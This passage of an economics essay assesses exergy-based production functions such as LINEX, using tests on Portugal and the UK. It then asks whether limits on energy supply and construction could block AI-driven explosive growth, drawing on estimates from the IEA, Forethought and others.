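### Tests in Portugal and the United Kingdom

In *Useful Exergy Is Key in Obtaining Plausible Aggregate Production Functions*, Santos, Domingos and colleagues (2018) set a stricter test than a high R². They looked for cointegration, a stable long-run relationship between series that aren't merely rising at the same time. They also required the inputs to Granger-cause output and ruled out negative elasticities.

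They applied this to Portugal from 1960 to 2009. According to Heun and colleagues' summary, the Solow residual disappeared once the inputs were adjusted for quality, and energy use was a good indicator of how intensively the economy used its capital. This is encouraging for useful work, but it suggests a different role from the one in LINEX. Energy may matter because it indicates how much of the machinery is running, and the machinery itself may explain much of the growth. Better measurement of capital and labour also helped remove the residual.

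In *Thermodynamic Efficiency Gains and their Role*, Sakai, Brockway and colleagues (2018) built a 57-equation model of the United Kingdom's economy covering 1971–2013. They reran the model six times, each time holding one variable at its 1971 level, and measured how much growth fell. In the full model, output grew by 2.34% a year from 1976 to 2013.

| Variable held at its 1971 level | Growth lost, percentage points a year |
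|---|---|
| Capital investment | 0.64 |
| Efficiency of converting purchased energy into useful work | 0.57 |
| Useful work | 0.18 |
| Labour | 0.14 |
| Purchased energy | −0.01 |
| Energy prices | −0.09 |

Efficiency accounts for about a quarter of growth by this measure, almost as much as investment. Sakai and colleagues point out that the contributions do not add up to total growth. The labour figure also looks wrong, because their results for shorter periods average about 0.34.

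They present the results as support for Ayres and Warr, but the third row doesn't fit that account. If efficiency raises output by supplying more useful work, freezing useful work should do at least as much damage as freezing efficiency, because an economy with frozen efficiency can still get more useful work by burning more fuel. In the model, freezing useful work does less than a third as much damage, so most of the benefit of efficiency must come from something else, such as lower costs or the investment that accompanies it.

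Sakai and colleagues also assumed that energy matters more than its cost share suggests and that energy and capital are mainly complements. UKERC's *Energy efficiency contributed 25% of UK economic growth since 1971* explains that changes in efficiency can affect the whole economy in this model, whereas conventional models often let them act only through prices. Because the result depends on these assumptions, it cannot be evidence for them, though it is a useful estimate for anyone who accepts them.

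### Exergy without a production function

Furse proposes keeping the measurements and dropping the production function. Ayres and Warr themselves wrote in their book that the case against such functions "seems overwhelming". They used one anyway, arguing in the spirit of Milton Friedman that a model's assumptions need not be realistic if it reproduces the data. Furse replies that this defence fails when so many models reproduce the same data.

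Furse also argues that the approach contradicts itself. Ayres and Warr hold that nothing can replace energy, yet in a Cobb-Douglas function enough capital can make up for almost any loss of it. The criticism applies less strongly to LINEX, which limits such substitution. Furse prefers models in which each technology needs its inputs in fixed proportions, and those proportions change only as technology develops. In these models, demand can also hold output below what the available inputs could produce.

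Furse argues from the measurements alone that productivity growth is likely to keep slowing. Purchased exergy per worker has been roughly flat worldwide since the 1970s, and efficiency gets harder to improve as it approaches its physical limits. Growth would then have to come from more output per unit of useful work. Furse doubts we can rely on this, noting that the six countries with the highest ratios of output to useful work in 2019 were all tax havens, including Ireland, Singapore and Switzerland. Profits booked in a tax haven raise its GDP without extra production there.

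That is a good reason to distrust the top of the ranking, but it does not explain why the ratio has risen in the United States since the 1970s. Dropping the production function also leaves Furse without an elasticity, so Furse can say that slower gains in useful work will hold growth back, but not by how much.

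## Would energy supply hold back AI-driven explosive growth?

Ayres and Warr expected US growth to stop in the 2030s. Some researchers think AI could instead make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Such growth would need electricity for the AI systems and energy for the rest of a much larger economy.

### The claim

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as growth of world output above 30% a year, and judged it plausible by 2100 but far from certain. The main argument is that AI could restart a feedback loop. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do human work, including research, extra output could pay for more AI systems, which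 would raise output again.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. It argues that growth could become explosive even without new ideas. By its rough estimate, the computing power to match a human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could add digital workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year.

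Ayres and Warr are largely absent from this debate. Erdil and Besiroglu do not mention them when discussing energy. Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth*, calls energy a "glaring gap" in growth theory but does not cite Ayres, Warr or Kümmel. Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2026), in *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution*, cite a 1998 article by Ayres on economics and thermodynamics, but not Ayres and Warr's growth model. These writers' claims about energy are general and do not depend on LINEX or on any particular elasticity of useful work.

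### Electricity for AI

Data centres use a small but fast-growing share of the world's electricity. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects their consumption to rise from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world total. In 2025 they used 1.7% of the world's 28,600 TWh, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). In November 2026 the agency still thought that data centre demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

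These totals include ordinary computing such as storing files and running websites. The economist John Q (2026), in *AI Electricity use*, estimated from OpenAI's accounts that generative AI used about 1% of US electricity in 2025. John Q also calculated that AI companies would need extra electricity equal to half of current US demand to earn enough to justify their market valuations, considers that impossible, and concludes the valuations are wrong. But the calculation assumes AI companies will keep using as much electricity per dollar of revenue as they do now.

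That assumption looks doubtful. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes the fall in electricity use per AI task as faster than any other efficiency gain in the history of energy. Total use is still rising, because more people use AI and they give it longer tasks. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, compare this to Watt's steam engine, which used coal more efficiently and so made it worth burning in many more industries.

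In *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, Herrmann-Pillath (2025) combines this rebound effect with a physical argument. Erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, known as Landauer's limit, and real computers always release more. Herrmann-Pillath considers large language models especially wasteful because they process huge amounts of data. Since any gain in efficiency would also lead people to use more AI, Herrmann-Pillath concludes that explosive growth is impossible.

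The conclusion doesn't follow without an estimate of how close the limit is, and Herrmann-Pillath gives none. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips could become about 200 times as efficient with the present kind of technology, and more than a million times as efficient at Landauer's limit. When AI gets cheaper, people do use more of it, because it is worth more to them than it costs. This rebound effect holds growth back only if power supply cannot keep up with the extra demand.

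A rough calculation suggests that digital workers would need little power for computing. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 10^15 operations a second for the human brain, and Forethought puts current chips at about 10^13 operations per joule. That implies 100 watts per digital worker, about as much as a human body uses. A billion such workers would need about 880 TWh a year, less than the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. Cooling and idle chips would add to this total, and using a higher estimate for the brain would raise it tenfold. Even so, most of the energy in an explosively growing economy would probably go to making, moving and heating things.

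### Energy for a much larger economy

The following illustration does not come from any of these writers. Growth of 30% a year for ten years multiplies output by 13.8. Suppose output per unit of energy improves by 2% a year, which is faster than the 1.2% that Ayres and Warr assumed for the United States. Energy use must then grow by about 27% a year, reaching about eleven times its starting level after ten years.

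Naudé's data suggest a similar number. Between 1990 and 2024, energy use rose about 9% for each 10% rise in world output per head. If that pattern held and population stayed the same, the economy in the example would need about ten times as much energy.

Explosive growth could also need a good deal more energy. According to Contucci and colleagues, output per unit of energy nearly halved in England and Wales as steam engines and coal spread, from $0.21 to $0.11 per kilowatt-hour. They think AI could cause a similar drop, because companies are again adopting a profitable technology before anyone properly understands it. If output per unit of energy fell that far during the ten years, energy use would have to rise about 26-fold. This is a warning rather than a forecast, since they found no such drop when electricity or microelectronics spread.

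More efficient engines and furnaces could support only part of the growth. The US economy's exergy efficiency is 11% by one estimate, so even perfect conversion would yield only about nine times as much useful work from the same energy. The rest of the growth would have to come from more energy or from more output per unit of useful work, and the latter has no fixed physical limit.

Davidson, who has not studied the energy question in depth, expects explosive growth to bring large increases in both energy use and energy efficiency. Solar farms could spread across the world's deserts. AI could provide services with less energy than human workers need, and people might spend more on things like virtual reality, which use little energy. All this is possible, but the economy would have to change what it produces at an unprecedented speed for output per unit of energy to grow by 20% a year instead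 of 2%.

### How fast could energy supply grow?

Naudé quotes an estimate that the world uses energy equivalent to about 100 billion barrels of oil a year, or roughly 19 terawatts (TW). Eleven times as much would be about 215 TW, a little over a thousandth of the roughly 170,000 TW of sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere.

Erdil and Besiroglu make the same comparison with less favourable figures, including one for world energy use about twice as high. They still find room for energy use to grow a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold. They conclude that shortages of energy, land or capital are unlikely to block explosive growth. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures, and that solar power in space could provide a billion times more than that.

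Explosive growth would use up the room for energy use to grow on Earth within a few decades. At 27% a year, energy use would rise 3,000-fold in about 33 years. Naudé cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year for 400 years, the waste heat would boil the Earth's surface. At 27% a year, energy use would reach the same level in under 40 years. Growth would therefore have to slow eventually, but these limits would leave time for at least a decade of 30% annual growth.

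Building the equipment fast enough is a much harder problem. Solar generation grew by nearly 30% in 2024, slightly faster than the whole energy system would have to grow in the example. But it reached only about 2,100 TWh, an average of 0.24 TW. The first year of explosive growth would require about 5 TW of extra energy. Even if one unit of solar electricity did the work of three units of fuel, meeting that demand would take about thirty times the solar generation added in 2024. If solar kept growing by 30% a year, it would take more than twenty years to supply the extra energy that the example requires within ten.

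A company can have a data centre running in two to three years, but the energy system around it takes longer, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks. Naudé reports that at least 3,000 gigawatts of renewable power projects are waiting to connect to a grid.

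Naudé expects the world to have less energy in future, because fossil fuels will run down and renewables cannot replace them in time. The evidence for this is weaker. Naudé shows that renewables have so far added to fossil fuels instead of displacing them, so total energy supply has been growing.

Erdil and Besiroglu think investment could speed up enough. China sustained growth of around 10% a year for a long time and briefly reached about 15%, so 30% would be only twice the fastest rate already seen, and AI could help with the building. But China was copying technology that other countries had developed, and it could import equipment and fuel from the rest of the world, which the world as a whole can't do.

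Researchers at Forethought have estimated how fast production could grow if robots could build more robots. Each year US factories produce goods worth about half as much as their own buildings and equipment, so they could double in about two years if they made only more factories and machines. With AI running everything well, the researchers estimate that the first doubling would take about one year, and that later doublings would be faster as robots improved. They expect energy, rather than raw materials, to set the final limit on the number of robots.

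In the example, energy supply has to double about every three years, so a robot workforce that doubled every year could in principle build the added supply. But the one-year doubling time is an estimate for robots and factories, and it ignores resource constraints for simplicity. A power system also needs mines, land and long transmission lines, and often permission from the people who live nearby. Energy seems more likely to delay explosive growth than to rule it out. Today's construction industry could not support growth of 30% a year for long, so much depends on how soon robots could do most of the building.

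### Growth when energy falls behind

The effect of slow energy growth on output depends on energy's weight in production. If capital and labour, including AI workers, grow by 40% a year while useful work grows by only 3%, output growth is the weighted average of the two rates. With a weight of 5% for useful work, close to energy's share of costs, output at first grows by about 38% a year. With a weight of 70%, close to the figure in Furse's regression on world data, it grows by about 14%. Ayres and Warr's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 would give 22% to 25%, which is very fast but not explosive by Davidson's definition.

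These rates apply only at the start. Robots need electricity to work, so as they multiply, each extra unit of power becomes more valuable and energy's weight rises. The table starts with a weight of 5% and shows how output growth would change under different elasticities of substitution between useful work and the other inputs.

| Years since the start | Output growth, substitution 1 | Substitution 0.5 | Substitution 0.1 |
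|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 38% | 37% | 6% |
| 5 | 38% | 33% | 3% |
| 10 | 38% | 20% | 3% |

In the middle column, energy's weight rises from 5% to 53% in ten years, and growth drops below 30% in the seventh year. With very little substitution, explosive growth ends almost immediately.

The table is too pessimistic in one way. At a weight of 53%, energy suppliers would earn about half of all income in a competitive economy. Long before their share got that high, investors would build fewer robots and more power stations, so useful work would grow by more than 3%. How much more would again depend on the speed of construction.

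Energy's weight also matters in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, where growth accelerates if the inputs that investment can increase have a combined elasticity of at least 0.68. If energy supply were fixed and had a weight of 5%, the other inputs would have a combined elasticity of 0.95, which is above the threshold. With Ayres and Warr's estimate of energy's weight, the combined elasticity would be 0.5 to 0.6, and growth would not accelerate. This is probably the most direct way Ayres and Warr's argument could matter for the debate about AI. But investment can increase energy supply, so the comparison applies only while supply is fixed. It also relies on an elasticity for which the evidence is weak.

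### AI as capital or labour in LINEX

The result of putting AI into Ayres and Warr's own production function depends on whether AI counts as capital or as labour.

In national accounts, chips and data centres count as capital. Suppose capital grows by 40% a year while labour and useful work stay fixed, and the elasticity of capital starts at 0.49, as it did at the end of the earlier example. Output then grows by about 15% in the first year but only 7% in the third. LINEX limits how far capital alone can raise output, so output never rises by more than 63% in total, however much AI the economy adds. If LINEX were right, explosive growth would be impossible without a huge increase in useful work.

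But the argument for explosive growth is that AI would do people's work, so AI could just as well count as labour. Suppose capital and labour both grow by 40% a year and useful work by 3%, from the same starting values. Output growth begins at 21%, falls to about 13% after four years and then rises to 37% after ten. By then the elasticity of useful work has dropped from 0.51 to 0.08, and it soon turns negative. The function therefore gives energy almost no effect on output just when energy has become scarcest relative to capital and labour, which is the opposite of what Ayres and Warr believed.

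This odd result comes from using the function far outside the conditions it was made for. Useful work grew much faster than hours of labour in the twentieth century, and billions of AI workers would reverse that. The 2012 version, which treats information technology as a separate input, has the same problem, because computers had not replaced workers on nearly that scale. Other functions that fit the same century equally well could give very different results for an economy full of AI workers.
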